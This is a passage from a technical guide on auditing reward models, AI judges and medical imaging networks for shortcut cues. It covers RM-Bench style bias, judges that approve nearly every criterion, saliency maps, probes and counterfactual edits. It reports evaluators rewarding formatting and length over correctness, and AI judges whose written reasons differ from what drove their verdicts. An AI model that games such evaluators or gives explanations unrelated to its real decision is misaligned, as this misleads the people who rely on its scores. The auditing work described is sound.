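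Matching can also remove legitimate information. Older people break their hips more often, so a model that uses age will make better predictions. Badgeley and colleagues argue that using age is acceptable when a model works alone. But a doctor who already knows the patient's age and combines it with the model's score counts age twice. In a simulation, adding patient data to the image score as if the two were independent gave an AUC of 0.84, compared with 0.86 for a model trained on both together. The loss was small, but the doctor could not tell how much of the score was new information.

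Matching on these variables does not remove the fracture from the image. A model that can detect fractures should still rank the patient with one higher, so a fall to 0.52 is serious. Matching is riskier with graded work, where a cue can be part of the quality. If an auditor matches medical answers on how many warning signs they mention, the test can no longer show whether the evaluator rewards completeness. The auditor should match on features that ought not to affect the verdict, such as bold text, and rely on experts to decide the doubtful cases.

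### Crossing correctness with style

Suppose the better answer is longer in 80 of 100 test pairs. An evaluator that always picks the longer answer is 80% accurate. Splitting the pairs shows that the evaluator is 100% accurate where the better answer is longer and 0% accurate where it is shorter. On a matched set, with 50 pairs of each kind, the evaluator is 50% accurate. An auditor who has only unmatched pairs should at least report accuracy where the better answer is shorter or plainer.

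Standard test sets contain cues of this kind. *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (2026) points out that in the mathematics section of RewardBench, the preferred answer often boxes the final result, while the rejected one gives it after the heading "# Answer". A reward model could use the box to choose the right answer without checking the mathematics.

*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) is a test set in which style does not predict correctness. GPT-4o wrote the correct answers and most of the incorrect ones, so the writer's identity is rarely a cue. Each answer comes in three versions: short, detailed in plain text, and detailed with Markdown formatting such as headings and bold text. The benchmark pairs every correct version with every incorrect one, which gives nine combinations.

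| | Incorrect, short | Incorrect, detailed | Incorrect, formatted |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Correct, short** | Normal | Hard | Hard |
| **Correct, detailed** | Easy | Normal | Hard |
| **Correct, formatted** | Easy | Easy | Normal |

The correct answer has the more elaborate style in the Easy pairs, the two answers have the same style in the Normal pairs, and the incorrect answer has the more elaborate style in the Hard pairs. An evaluator that always chose the more elaborate answer, and guessed when the styles matched, would score 100% on Easy, 50% on Normal and 0% on Hard. An evaluator unaffected by style would score about the same on all three.

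The best of nearly 40 reward models, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, scored 89.0% on Easy, 74.7% on Normal and 46.6% on Hard. Its Hard score was 28.4% in mathematics and 30.7% in code, so in those two subjects it usually preferred an elaborate wrong answer to a simpler right one. A factual error can have very little effect on a score. One reward model gave 4.48 to a correct sentence about Schrödinger's cat and 4.47 to the same sentence with "entanglement" in place of "superposition". Adding a clause about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics to the wrong sentence raised its score to 4.66.

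Some of the drop on Hard may be more excusable, because GPT-4o made the short versions by summarising the detailed ones, and a summary may omit steps that an evaluator needs to check the result. The evaluator should still reject the wrong answer, but it has less evidence for the right one.

Splitting an existing test set can also understate the problem. FsfairX was right on 77.9% of the RewardBench pairs in step one where the better answer was shorter, but a FsfairX model scored only 43.3% on RM-Bench's Hard pairs. Liu and colleagues explain that older benchmarks often took the better answer from a strong model and the worse one from a weak model. Such pairs differ in many ways besides length, and an evaluator can use the other differences to choose correctly.

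### Newer scores on RM-Bench

Some later reward models do far better. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) describes a family of models trained on 26 million preference pairs curated by people and language models. The best version also learned from discarded pairs with their labels reversed. Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning in Practice*, trained a model on an ordinary public preference dataset and found that it still had the old weakness. They then weighted some training pairs more heavily to reduce it. The table shows percentage accuracy.

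| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B (2024) | 89.0 | 74.7 | 46.6 |
| SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct (2024 test) | 57.5 | 67.6 | 69.4 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-0.6B | 90.3 | 78.0 | 54.8 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 91.9 | 85.7 | 70.1 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 97.0 | 95.0 | 86.5 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B-40M | 97.6 | 96.9 | 93.5 |
| Gemma 2 9B, ordinary training (2026) | 87.6 | 70.6 | 42.4 |
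| Gemma 2 9B, reweighted training (2026) | 73.6 | 69.1 | 56.6 |

The best model has almost closed the gap, but an auditor can't assume that another recent model, or another from the same family, has done so too. The two V2 models with 8 billion parameters were trained on the same 26 million pairs, yet their scores on Hard differ by 16 points.

The auditor also needs all three scores: Easy, Normal and Hard. Reweighting raised the Hard score of Wang and colleagues' model by 14.2 points and lowered its Easy score by 14.0, while its Normal score fell slightly. The model relied less on style but was no better at recognising correct answers. SOLAR scored higher on Hard than on Easy, which suggests that it favoured short or plain answers. Its Hard score of 69.4% alone would have made it look like the least biased of the early models.

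Reweighting also had the side effect of making the model much worse on harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill an enemy in a video game. The researchers traced most of the decline to a small class of training pairs. *SteerRM* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) avoided retraining by switching off ten internal features that respond to Markdown. This raised the Hard score by an average of 7.3 points across six reward models while roughly preserving their overall accuracy.

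Papers often report only the overall RM-Bench score, which is the average of the Easy, Normal and Hard scores. For example, *Skill-RM* (2026) reports 91.5% for an AI judge built on Qwen3.5-27B and 84.2% for one built on a larger Qwen model. Since no score can exceed 100%, the first judge must have scored at least 74.5% on Hard (3 × 91.5 − 200). The second could have scored as little as 52.6%, which is close to chance.

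RM-Bench covers general knowledge, code, mathematics and safety, so a good score on it doesn't show that an evaluator is reliable on medical or scientific work. An auditor could build the same grid for medicine by starting with a correct answer and a copy with one serious error, such as a wrong dose. A language model would rewrite each in the three styles, and a clinician would check that the medical content hadn't changed. Questions that ask for a particular style belong in a separate group, because style is part of the quality of their answers. Reward models still often misjudge such preferences. The best of 24 models ordered only 70% of pairs correctly on *RMGAP* (2026), a benchmark of diverse preferences with style-controlled answers.

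### Judges that approve nearly everything

The simplest useful split for an AI judge that marks rubric criteria is the one from step two, which separates criteria that physicians marked as met from those they marked as not met. The table gives the results from *MAM-AI* for five judges on 6,853 physician-labelled verdicts from HealthBench. The overall agreement figures include only verdicts on which the physicians agreed with one another.

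| Judge | Overall agreement | Met | Not met | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "met" | 85.2% | 100% | 0% | 50.0% |
| Llama-4 Maverick | 88.7% | 96.3% | 44.6% | 70.5% |
| Nemotron-253B | 87.4% | 92.9% | 55.3% | 74.1% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 81.6% | 84.0% | 67.9% | 76.0% |
| GPT-5-mini | 79.1% | 80.7% | 69.5% | 75.1% |
| GPT-5 | 71.8% | 70.1% | 81.9% | 76.0% |

Llama-4 Maverick is the best judge by overall agreement and GPT-5 is the worst, scoring well below a rule that approves everything. But Maverick approved 55% of the criteria that the answers failed, while GPT-5 approved only 18%. GPT-5 was too strict, rejecting 30% of the criteria that physicians considered met, but its balanced accuracy is still tied for the highest.

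The researchers chose gpt-oss-120b partly because its overall rate of "met" verdicts was closest to the physicians' and partly because they could run it themselves. That choice is sensible for estimating a system's average score. When the goal is to screen out dangerous answers, a missed failure may do more harm than a false alarm, so GPT-5's strictness could be an advantage. The auditor should therefore decide which error matters more before comparing the judges.

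The auditor can split the "not met" cases again by a cue from step one. If a judge wrongly approves 20% of failed criteria in short answers and 50% in long ones, it will favour systems that write long answers, even if its total number of approvals matches the physicians'. Physicians marked only about 15% of the agreed criteria as not met, so these groups quickly become small, and the auditor may have to collect more failed answers to compare them.

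## Step five: looking inside the model and reading its reasons

An auditor with access to a model's internals can calculate which parts of an input affected a particular output and which features the model's activations encode. With an AI judge, the auditor can also read its written explanation. These methods can reveal a cue that nobody listed in step one, but they are weak evidence that the model relies on it.

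### How a saliency map is computed

A saliency map gives every pixel a number for its effect on the output and displays the numbers as colours over the scan. The simplest version uses the gradient. For an output f and a pixel with brightness xᵢ,

saliency of pixel i = ∂f / ∂xᵢ

A saliency map scores each pixel by how quickly the model's output would change if that pixel became slightly brighter and the others stayed the same. Software calculates this for all pixels at once by working backwards through the network, as it does in training. According to *A Survey on Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Techniques*, such maps don't distinguish a pixel that supports a diagnosis from one that counts against it.

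The gradient measures how the output responds to very small changes in the input, so it can miss a cue that the model relies on. Suppose a model's output is 1 / (1 + e^(−10t)), where t is the brightness of a hospital tag, from 0 (absent) to 1 (fully visible). The output is 0.5 without the tag and 0.99995 with it. But the curve is almost flat at t = 1, where the gradient is about 0.0005, so the map would show the tag as unimportant.

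A method called Integrated Gradients avoids this by fading from a reference image to the real one and averaging the gradient along the way. Expected Gradients repeats the calculation with many reference images:

importance of pixel i = average of (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∂f / ∂xᵢ

Here x′ is a reference image, and the software takes the gradient at random points between x′ and x. In the example, if the reference image has no tag, the result is 0.99995 − 0.5, or about 0.50, which is the tag's whole effect.

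### COVID-19 models that recognised the dataset

Early in the pandemic, several teams reported networks that detected COVID-19 on chest radiographs with high accuracy. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, noticed that the positive images in these studies came from one source and the negative images from another. Allen School (2021), a news report from the researchers' department at the University of Washington, calls this worst-case confounding. Every consistent difference between the sources predicts the disease perfectly, so a network can learn to recognise only the dataset.

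The team built a dataset in the same way. Its 408 positive radiographs came from an online repository that had gathered them from scientific papers and websites, and its 112,120 negative ones came from the NIH collection that Zech and colleagues used. A second dataset, from the Valencia region of Spain, had 1,596 images in the COVID-19 collection and 96,270 negative images from a single hospital. The researchers trained networks on each dataset and tested them on both.

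The AUC fell from 0.995 on new patients from the training dataset to 0.70 on the other dataset. When the datasets were swapped, it fell from 0.992 to 0.76. Since chance is 0.5, the networks lost 60% and 47% of their advantage over chance. Simpler networks had the same problem. The Spanish patients were counted as positive based on laboratory tests, so some of them may have had no visible signs in their lungs. But the drop persisted when the team counted an image as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19.

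The researchers then made saliency maps with Expected Gradients, using COVID-negative radiographs as the reference images. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also frequently highlighted the markers that label the left or right side of the body, arrows drawn on the image, the image edges, the diaphragm and the heart's outline. Radiologists don't normally use these areas to assess COVID-19, and the edges and diaphragm probably reflect how staff positioned the patient.

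The team trained generative adversarial networks to look for differences that the maps might miss. In these, one network alters images and another is trained to distinguish the altered images from real ones. The altering networks learned to make negative radiographs resemble positive ones, and vice versa. They changed the cloudiness of the lungs, a real sign of the disease, but they also added or removed side markers and changed the brightness of the borders.

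Such images show how the two collections differ, but a classifier may ignore some of those differences. So the team gave the altered images to the COVID-19 classifiers, which reliably assigned them to the new class. Together, the changes were enough to reverse the prediction, though this test can't show which ones mattered.

Changing single features was more informative. The researchers swapped the side markers between a COVID-19-positive image and a negative one. In another image, they moved the shoulders to the top corners, where shoulders tended to appear in positive images. The table gives the results in log odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), where 0 is an even chance, and converts them to probabilities of COVID-19.

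| Edit | Log odds before | Log odds after | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive image gets the negative image's marker | 10.00 | 4.37 | 99.995% | 98.8% |
| Negative image gets the positive image's marker | −13.86 | −0.01 | 1 in a million | 49.8% |
| Shoulders moved up in a negative image | −11.24 | −4.77 | 1 in 76,000 | 0.8% |

As a control, the team swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. The reported p-values imply that none of them lowered the positive image's score as much as the marker did, and that only four raised the negative image's score more. One marker moved the negative image from a near-certain negative to an even chance of being positive. The positive image stayed positive with the wrong marker, so the network must have used other features too. These results come from individual images, so they do not show how often a marker would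 change a diagnosis.

### Cues that travel with the disease

Even the AUCs of 0.70 and 0.76 on outside data may depend partly on shortcuts. DeGrave and colleagues trained networks to predict the patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam, and the networks still had an AUC of at least 0.949 on the other dataset. If more men than women had COVID-19 in both places, a classifier could use sex as a cue and external validation would not reveal it. Patient positioning also differed between positive and negative images similarly in both datasets.

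The team concludes that only a minority of the networks' performance came from real signs of COVID-19. This is plausible, but the experiments did not measure it. They show that a network can recognise a patient's sex at a new hospital, but not that the COVID-19 classifiers used that information.

Because external tests can miss such cues, DeGrave and colleagues argue that hospitals should not deploy a model until someone has examined it with explainable AI, the general name for methods like these. Janizek adds in the Allen School report that a model may seem to behave well on a few radiographs, and that its problems become clear only over many images.

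### Saliency maps when nobody has named the cue

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested whether post hoc explanation methods work when the auditor doesn't know what to look for. They built networks that depended on a known cue. For one network, they pasted a hospital tag onto every hand radiograph of a child who had not reached puberty, and the network learned to estimate bone age from the tag. Other cues were a striped pattern and a blurred background. They also used knee radiographs and photographs of dogs. They confirmed that each network relied on its cue by adding the cue to new images. For comparison, they trained normal networks that did not rely on any of the cues.

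For a network that depends on the tag, the ideal map marks only the tag. The researchers used the structural similarity index to measure how closely the real maps resembled this ideal. Two random images score close to 0 on this index, and anything above 0.75 is high. The table compares the two kinds of network on images that contain the tag. A high score is correct for the dependent network but a false alarm for the normal one.

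| Method | Hands, dependent | Hands, normal | Dogs, dependent | Dogs, normal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided Backprop | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

All four methods highlighted the tag when the network used it, but they also tended to highlight it when the network did not. On the dog photographs, the plain gradient highlighted the tag slightly more in the normal network than in the one that used the tag. The colour scale may contribute to these false alarms. If the colours show each pixel's rank, as in the COVID-19 study, some pixels are always at the top of the scale, even when none has much effect.

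None of the methods reliably revealed the blur. A blurred background has no single object for a map to mark, and a viewer who sees the background highlighted may not realize that its sharpness is the reason.

An auditor who doesn't know about the tag may also be looking at images that lack it, and a map can't highlight a tag that isn't in the image. For three of the four methods, the dependent and normal networks' maps of untagged hand radiographs did differ, with a similarity of only 0.35 to 0.39. But an auditor usually has just one network and no normal version to compare it with.

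### What 200 people concluded from the explanations

In the same study, researchers asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, whether they would recommend using a dog-breed classifier. They answered on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The researchers told only one of the two groups that the classifier might rely on irrelevant cues.

Some participants saw only the predictions, and others also saw SmoothGrad maps, concept scores, or the training images that had most influenced a prediction. A concept score requires a simple classifier trained to separate examples with and without a feature, such as a tag, by the network's activations. The classifier gives a direction in the activations that corresponds to the feature, and the score measures whether moving in that direction raises the output for a class. The table shows the median recommendations.

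| Participants saw | Not told, normal model | Not told, dependent model | Told, normal model | Told, dependent model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad maps | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Participants who had not been warned did not conclusively reject the dependent model with any method. Those who had been warned rejected it only with concept scores, which require someone to name the cue in advance. The maps helped somewhat, as the dependent model's median rating was 3 with them and 4 without, while the normal model's stayed at 4. But 3 is the middle of the scale, and a team could still deploy a model with that rating. The participants judged dog photographs, so radiologists looking at chest images might do better or worse.

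### How both studies can be right

DeGrave and colleagues strongly suspected a shortcut before they drew a map, because they knew that the positive and negative images came from different places. Their most convincing cues were visible objects in a fixed part of the images they examined. They also combined the maps with other tests. A drop in performance on outside data suggested a shortcut, the maps suggested which one, and swapping the markers confirmed it when compared with swapping random patches.

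Adebayo and colleagues removed these advantages, so their participants had to discover the cue and judge the model from the explanation alone. In both studies, a map could reveal a visible cue to someone who was looking for it. The false alarms in Adebayo and colleagues' study also show why the marker swaps were necessary, because a map could have highlighted a marker that the network did not use.

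The opposite error matters just as much in an audit. *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta, Gui and colleagues, 2021) compared seven saliency methods with radiologists. Two radiologists outlined each abnormality, and three others marked the same images to provide a human benchmark. A map scored a hit if its strongest pixel fell inside the outline. The best method, Grad-CAM, had a significantly lower hit rate than the radiologists on seven of ten findings, and the differences on the other three were not significant.

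One of the ten findings was support devices, a category that includes tubes such as chest drains. The network detected these devices with an AUC of 0.969, but the map's strongest pixel fell on the device only 35.7% of the time. If a map can miss a device that the network was trained to find, a drain left unmarked on the map is poor evidence that a collapsed-lung model doesn't use drains. Saporta and colleagues caution that they can't tell whether the mapping method or the network causes the misses, since a network might recognise a device from something beside it.

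Saliency maps can be worse for three-dimensional scans. In *Medical slice transformer for improved diagnosis and explainability on 3D medical images*, a radiologist reviewed 150 Grad-CAM maps from a conventional 3D network. Only 37 highlighted a slice that contained the lesion, and none pointed to the lesion's core.

### Probes inside a chest X-ray model

A probe is a simple classifier that an auditor trains on a model's internal activations, like the one that separated long answers from short ones in step one. By training a probe on each layer, the auditor can see where in the network a piece of information becomes available. In *There Are No Shortcuts to Anywhere Worth Going*, Boland, Goatman and colleagues (2024) used a related method to locate shortcuts and found that a shortcut's visual complexity correlates with the depth at which it appears and with how heavily the network relies on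 it.

In *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026) attached 17 probes to the image network of MedCLIP, a model trained on medical images and text. They kept the network fixed and trained the probes to detect collapsed lungs in the NIH radiographs. At each layer, they measured confidence as the distance between the predicted probability and 0.5.

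Confidence stayed low for the first 13 blocks of layers and then rose, mainly for patients with a collapsed lung. Among patients without a collapsed lung, confidence was higher when the image was labelled as showing a drain. Earlier experiments with artificial cues had found that small objects, such as a red square, affect the later layers, while noise across the whole image affects the earlier ones. Pedersen and colleagues therefore interpret the late rise as a sign that the model relies on drains.

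The evidence for this is weak. A collapsed lung is also a local feature, so a network that detected it properly might show the same late rise. Confidence is measured as distance from 0.5, so probabilities of 0.1 and 0.9 count as equally confident. The probe's higher confidence for patients with a drain but no collapsed lung could therefore mean that its probability of a collapsed lung was closer to 1 or closer to 0.

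The final probe's AUC was 0.840 for images with drains and 0.812 for images without. This gap is far smaller than the one Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues found on NIH images (0.81 versus 0.66), but the two tests made different comparisons. Theirs compared collapsed lungs that had a drain with other images that had none, so a network could score higher by detecting the drain. In the MedCLIP test set, the drain group has 1,692 images with a collapsed lung and 10,494 without, all labelled as showing a drain. Detecting the drain doesn't help within that group, so even a network that relied on drains could show a small gap.

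The labels are unreliable too. Non-experts labelled the drains in images of collapsed lungs, and a network trained on their annotations labelled the other images. Pedersen and colleagues looked at five images and found drains in three that were labelled "no drain". Five images are too few to estimate an error rate, but such errors mix the two groups and would tend to hide a real difference between them.

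*Ensuring Medical AI Safety* (Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to improve such labels. The auditor starts with a few images known to contain the cue and uses them to find the cue's direction in the activations, as for a concept score. Software ranks the remaining images by how far their activations point in that direction, and a person checks the top-ranked ones. The corrected labels then give a better direction for the next round. This would reduce the work of labelling drains, though someone has to recognise the cue first.

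The clearest hint of a shortcut in the MedCLIP study comes from its ordinary scores. The researchers also tested detection of collapsed lungs in PadChest, a Spanish image collection, and reported an AUC of 0.875 overall, 0.801 on images from Philips scanners and 0.852 on images from another manufacturer's scanners. The overall AUC is higher than the AUC for either group, as it was when Zech and colleagues pooled images from two hospitals. In the test set, 78 of the 82 collapsed lungs came from Philips scanners, so ranking patients by scanner alone would give an AUC of about 0.73.

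These figures imply that the probe ranked a Philips patient with a collapsed lung above a patient without one 80% of the time when both images came from a Philips, and at least 94% of the time when the second patient's image came from the other scanner. The probe may have used traces of the scanner, or the patients examined on the other machine may have been healthier. The AUC of 0.852 for the other machine is also very uncertain because it is based on only four collapsed lungs.

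### Which words affected an evaluator's score

An auditor can make a saliency map of a text in much the same way. A language model converts each word or part of a word into a list of numbers, and the gradient of the score with respect to those numbers gives the word's importance. The score is the reward for a reward model, and for an AI judge the auditor can use the log odds of "met" against "not met". Computing the gradient requires access to the model's internal numbers, which companies rarely provide for commercial judges. Without that access, the auditor can still delete one word or sentence at a time and record how the verdict changes.

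Such a map should work best for a cue that sits in particular words. If an evaluator penalises hedging, the words "I'm not entirely sure" may stand out. Length, tone and organisation should be harder to see because they belong to the whole answer. If an evaluator rewards length, the map might assign a little importance to every sentence, and the auditor would see nothing unusual.

The imaging results also suggest caution about words that do stand out on the map. A drug's name may stand out because the evaluator checked that the drug was correct or because it rewards technical vocabulary, and the map would look the same in both cases. In 2021, Bastings and colleagues tested word-level methods on text classifiers with planted cues. Adebayo and colleagues report that how well a method worked depended on the task, the cue and the dataset. An auditor should therefore plant a known cue in a similar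 evaluator and check that the chosen method finds it.

### Internal features and sparse autoencoders

Concept scores and probes need a named feature, but an auditor can also search the activations for features nobody has named. The difficulty is that one unit in a network may respond to several unrelated things, and one concept may be spread over many units. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to separate them. Its encoder turns a layer's activations h into a much longer list of features f, most of which are zero for any given text, and its decoder rebuilds the activations from that list. Training minimises

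‖h − decoder(f)‖² + λ × (sum of the sizes of the features)

The first term penalises errors in the rebuilt activations. The second penalises using many features at once, and λ sets the balance between the two terms. People then examine the texts that activate a feature most strongly and name the feature.

Sun and colleagues used this method to find the formatting features they later switched off in reward models. They generated 500 pairs of answers with the same words, one formatted in Markdown and one in plain text. They calculated how much more active each feature was in the formatted version and favoured features with a large and consistent difference. Most of the leading candidates were in layers 1 to 3, near the input.

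One of these features responded to the double asterisks that mark bold text, but an AI model that proposed names for the features had described it as "sections highlighting key features or attributes of items or concepts". An auditor who read only that description could think the reward model was responding to important content. The example texts are therefore more reliable than the names.

The autoencoders were trained on the base model, before developers turned it into a reward model. They reconstructed the activations accurately up to layer 9, but the errors grew sharply after that, so they were of little use for studying the later layers, where the network combines formatting with meaning. Even in the earlier layers, replacing the original activations with the reconstructed ones changed the reward by 0.65 to 1.14. That is substantial on the Bradley-Terry scale, where a gap of 1 between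 two answers means a 73% probability that the higher-scoring one is preferred.

Finding a feature also doesn't show how much it affects the verdict. Sun and colleagues found the same formatting features in several reward models built on Llama 3.1, but the features contributed different amounts to each model's score. Fein and colleagues found a similar result for length using probes.

### When a judge and a clinician give different reasons

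Asking an AI judge to explain its verdict in words seems like the easiest way to find out what it responded to. An auditor can check whether the explanation matches an expert's and whether it describes what produced the verdict, but a judge could pass one check and fail the other.

*Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (DeLucia, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compares the explanations that AI judges and clinicians gave when deciding whether answers to patients left out important information. The judges were Llama 3.3-70B, the medical model OpenBioLLM-70B and GPT-5 Mini, with several kinds of rubric. The answers came from 1,281 HealthBench conversations and from MedExpert, a set of 540 answers to questions about prenatal care and young adults' mental health.

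Among cases where the judge and the clinicians both rated the answer incomplete, their reasons matched fully in 24.6%, partly in 45.2% and not at all in 30.2%. In one case, the clinician objected that an answer about lifting weights during pregnancy did not warn against weights that could fall on the abdomen. The judge's explanation was that the answer did not say when to stop exercising or mention conditions such as pre-eclampsia, a dangerous rise in blood pressure. A developer who used that explanation to revise the answer would not have fixed the omission that worried the clinician.

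The comparison was lenient in one respect, because a judge received full credit for naming the clinician's concern even if it also listed many others. When the judge and the clinician both considered the answer complete, their reasons matched fully in 49.4% of cases and not at all in 49.3%. When the judge missed an incomplete answer, its reasons most often didn't mention the clinician's concern at all. When it wrongly called an answer incomplete, it had usually flagged a gap that the clinician considered non-essential.

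Many of the shared verdicts were probably coincidences. The judges' AUC for detecting incomplete answers was between 0.49 and 0.66, excluding a HealthBench checklist test whose reference was built in nearly the same way as the judges' scores. To catch 90% of the incomplete answers, clinicians would have had to review at least 90% of all answers, which is no better than choosing at random. With one rubric, GPT-5 Mini flagged essentially every incomplete MedExpert answer, but only 34% of the answers it flagged were incomplete, the same share as in the whole set. A judge that flags almost everything will often agree with a clinician's verdict without having found the same problem.

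The percentages are less certain than they look. GPT-5 Mini, one of the judges being tested, also decided whether the reasons matched, guided by a few examples the researchers had labelled. On HealthBench, clinicians wrote the criteria, but GPT-4.1 decided which ones each answer met, so the "clinician" verdict was partly an AI judge's. Stronger judges are now available and may do better. To interpret the 24.6%, an auditor also needs to know how often two clinicians would name the same omission, since physicians disagree about verdicts too.

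An AI judge's explanation may not be what produced its verdict, even if it matches the clinician's. One of Han and Kim's judges in step three gave the right reason for failing a response but still passed it.

The auditor can treat the judge's explanation as a prediction. If the judge says an answer failed because it omitted the warning signs of a stroke, adding them should change the verdict. As a control, like the random patches in the COVID-19 study, the auditor can add an equally long but irrelevant passage to a second copy of the original answer. If both additions raise the score by the same amount, the judge was probably responding to length, whatever reason it gave.

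## Step six: editing one feature at a time

Adding the missing warning signs to an answer and grading it again is a counterfactual edit, which changes one feature of an input and leaves the rest alone. A correlation between a feature and the score can't show that a model uses the feature. Suppose an AI reviewer gives higher scores to papers with a confident tone. Authors with strong results have more reason to sound confident, so the reviewer may be rewarding the results. To test this, an auditor can make a confident copy and a hedged copy of the same paper, with the same results in both. If the confident copy keeps scoring higher, the reviewer must be responding to the tone or to something else the edit changed by accident.

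### The spurious score

Before Adebayo and colleagues could test whether saliency maps reveal a planted cue, they had to confirm that their networks relied on it. They started with inputs that lacked the cue and that the network did not assign to the cue's class. They then added the cue and counted how many inputs moved to that class:

spurious score = inputs that move to the cue's class / all inputs tested in this way

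Suppose a bone-age network was trained on hand radiographs in which the images of children who had not reached puberty carried a hospital tag. Given 100 radiographs without the tag, the network assigns 20 to the pre-puberty class. The auditor pastes the tag onto the other 80, and the network moves 72 of them to that class. The spurious score is 72/80, or 0.90. Adebayo and colleagues treated a network as dependent on a cue if its score was above 0.85, and as normal if its score was below 0.1 for every cue and class. They built their networks to be clear cases, so a real evaluator may well fall between these limits.

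When the evaluator ranks pairs of answers, the auditor takes pairs in which neither answer has the cue, adds the cue to the lower-ranked answer, and counts how often the ranking reverses. If adding bold text reverses the ranking in 50 of 200 pairs, the score is 0.25. For a judge with a rubric, the equivalent is the share of "not met" verdicts that become "met" after an edit unrelated to the criterion.

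AI judges can also change their verdicts on identical answers. The calculation starts with answers that lost the first time, and some of them lost by chance, so a second grading would reverse some pairs even without an edit. The auditor should therefore grade the unedited pairs twice. If 20 of the 200 reverse without an edit, the bold text accounts for a net increase of only 30 reversals, or 0.15. Reporting the average change in score also helps, because a cue can raise a losing answer's score without raising it enough to win.

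### Ink on the skin

DeGrave and colleagues swapped side markers on individual COVID-19 radiographs, with random patches as a control. *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance* (2019) describes a similar test on 130 skin lesions (23 melanomas and 107 benign moles). The researchers photographed each lesion with and without marks from a violet surgical pen, and cropped the marked photographs to remove the ink. A melanoma network approved as a medical device in Europe then assessed all three versions. The table converts the reported percentages into counts.

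| Images | Melanomas detected (of 23) | Benign moles flagged as melanoma (of 107) | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmarked | 22 | 17 | 0.969 |
| Marked | 23 | 58 | 0.922 |
| Marked, then cropped | 23 | 3 | 0.993 |

The ink more than tripled the false alarms. The network had not flagged 91 of the unmarked lesions, and the counts imply that it classified at least 42 of these as melanomas once they had ink around them. That gives a spurious score of at least 0.46, so the network relied partly on the ink. The researchers suspect that melanomas were marked more often than moles in the training images.

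The AUC fell by less than 0.05, because the ink raised the scores of melanomas and moles together and the AUC depends only on the order of the scores. An auditor who compared only AUCs could have overlooked the problem.

### Letting software propose the edit

A pen mark or a pasted tag tests a cue that somebody already suspects. *Reconstruction of Patient-Specific Confounders in AI-Based Radiologic Image Interpretation Using Generative Pretraining* (Han, Žigutytė and colleagues, 2023) used software to generate the edits. Its model, DiffChest, was trained on 515,704 chest radiographs. It summarises a radiograph as 512 numbers, from which a classifier estimates the probability of each finding. To edit a radiograph, the software shifts these numbers in the direction that raises the probability of, say, pneumonia. A diffusion model, which creates images by removing noise step by step, then generates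 a radiograph from the shifted numbers.

A radiologist with twelve years of experience examined radiographs that DiffChest had altered to show a disease. Besides signs of the disease, the new images contained catheters, drainage tubes, device wires and the wire loops that hold the breastbone together after surgery, although nobody had instructed the software to look for treatment devices.

Three radiologists then searched real radiographs for the cues that had appeared in the generated ones. They found traces of treatment in 24 of 30 images labelled as heart insufficiency, 12 of 30 with fluid around the lung and 5 of 30 with a collapsed lung. This confirms that the cues exist in the data but not that the classifier relies on them, because the generator may draw a tube whenever it draws the disease. An auditor could test the classifier's reliance on the tube by adding only the tube to radiographs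 of healthy patients and calculating the spurious score.

### Why an evaluator needs two kinds of edit

An auditor testing an AI evaluator needs to edit both style and content. Adding headings to a medical answer without changing the advice should not affect the verdict, but changing a dose from 5 mg to 50 mg while keeping the same style should. Neither kind of test is enough alone. For example, a judge that approves everything would pass every style test.

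Alharbi (2026), in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, had two open-weight models, Qwen2.5-VL-72B and Pixtral-Large, review 165 papers submitted to the machine-learning conference ICLR 2026. Alharbi hid the authors' affiliations in one version of each paper, replaced them with prestigious ones in another, and replaced them with obscure ones in a third. Qwen's average scores for these versions were 7.43, 7.44 and 7.38 out of 10, so its scoring appears fair.

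But when the models were given only the text, with affiliations hidden, their average scores were between 7.0 and 7.2 for every group of papers. Human reviewers had given the clear rejections 3.4 and the clear acceptances 6.8. The models also found only 12.1% of 145 planted errors, or 22.2% when prompted to cross-check the paper's claims. Because they respond to so little in a paper, these models would pass almost any test of bias.

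### Reward models choosing between edited answers

For the style test in step one, Bharadwaj and colleagues used 100 questions for each of five features. A language model rewrote an answer to add the feature, then rewrote the result to remove it, and the AI evaluators and people chose between the two rewrites. Comparing two rewrites isolates the feature better than comparing a rewrite with the original answer, because rewriting also fixes typos and introduces the model's own habits, and both rewrites contain those changes.

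An evaluator's overall preference for a feature may not show how often it disagrees with people on individual pairs. The reward models chose flattering answers less often than people did, which suggests no excess preference for flattery, but they disagreed with the majority vote of three people on 40.6% of the pairs.

Across the five features, the reward models disagreed with the majority vote an average of 39.4% of the time. A coin toss would disagree about half the time, so the models were not much better than chance at predicting which version people preferred. Some of the disagreement may be noise in the votes, since three people can split almost at random on close pairs.

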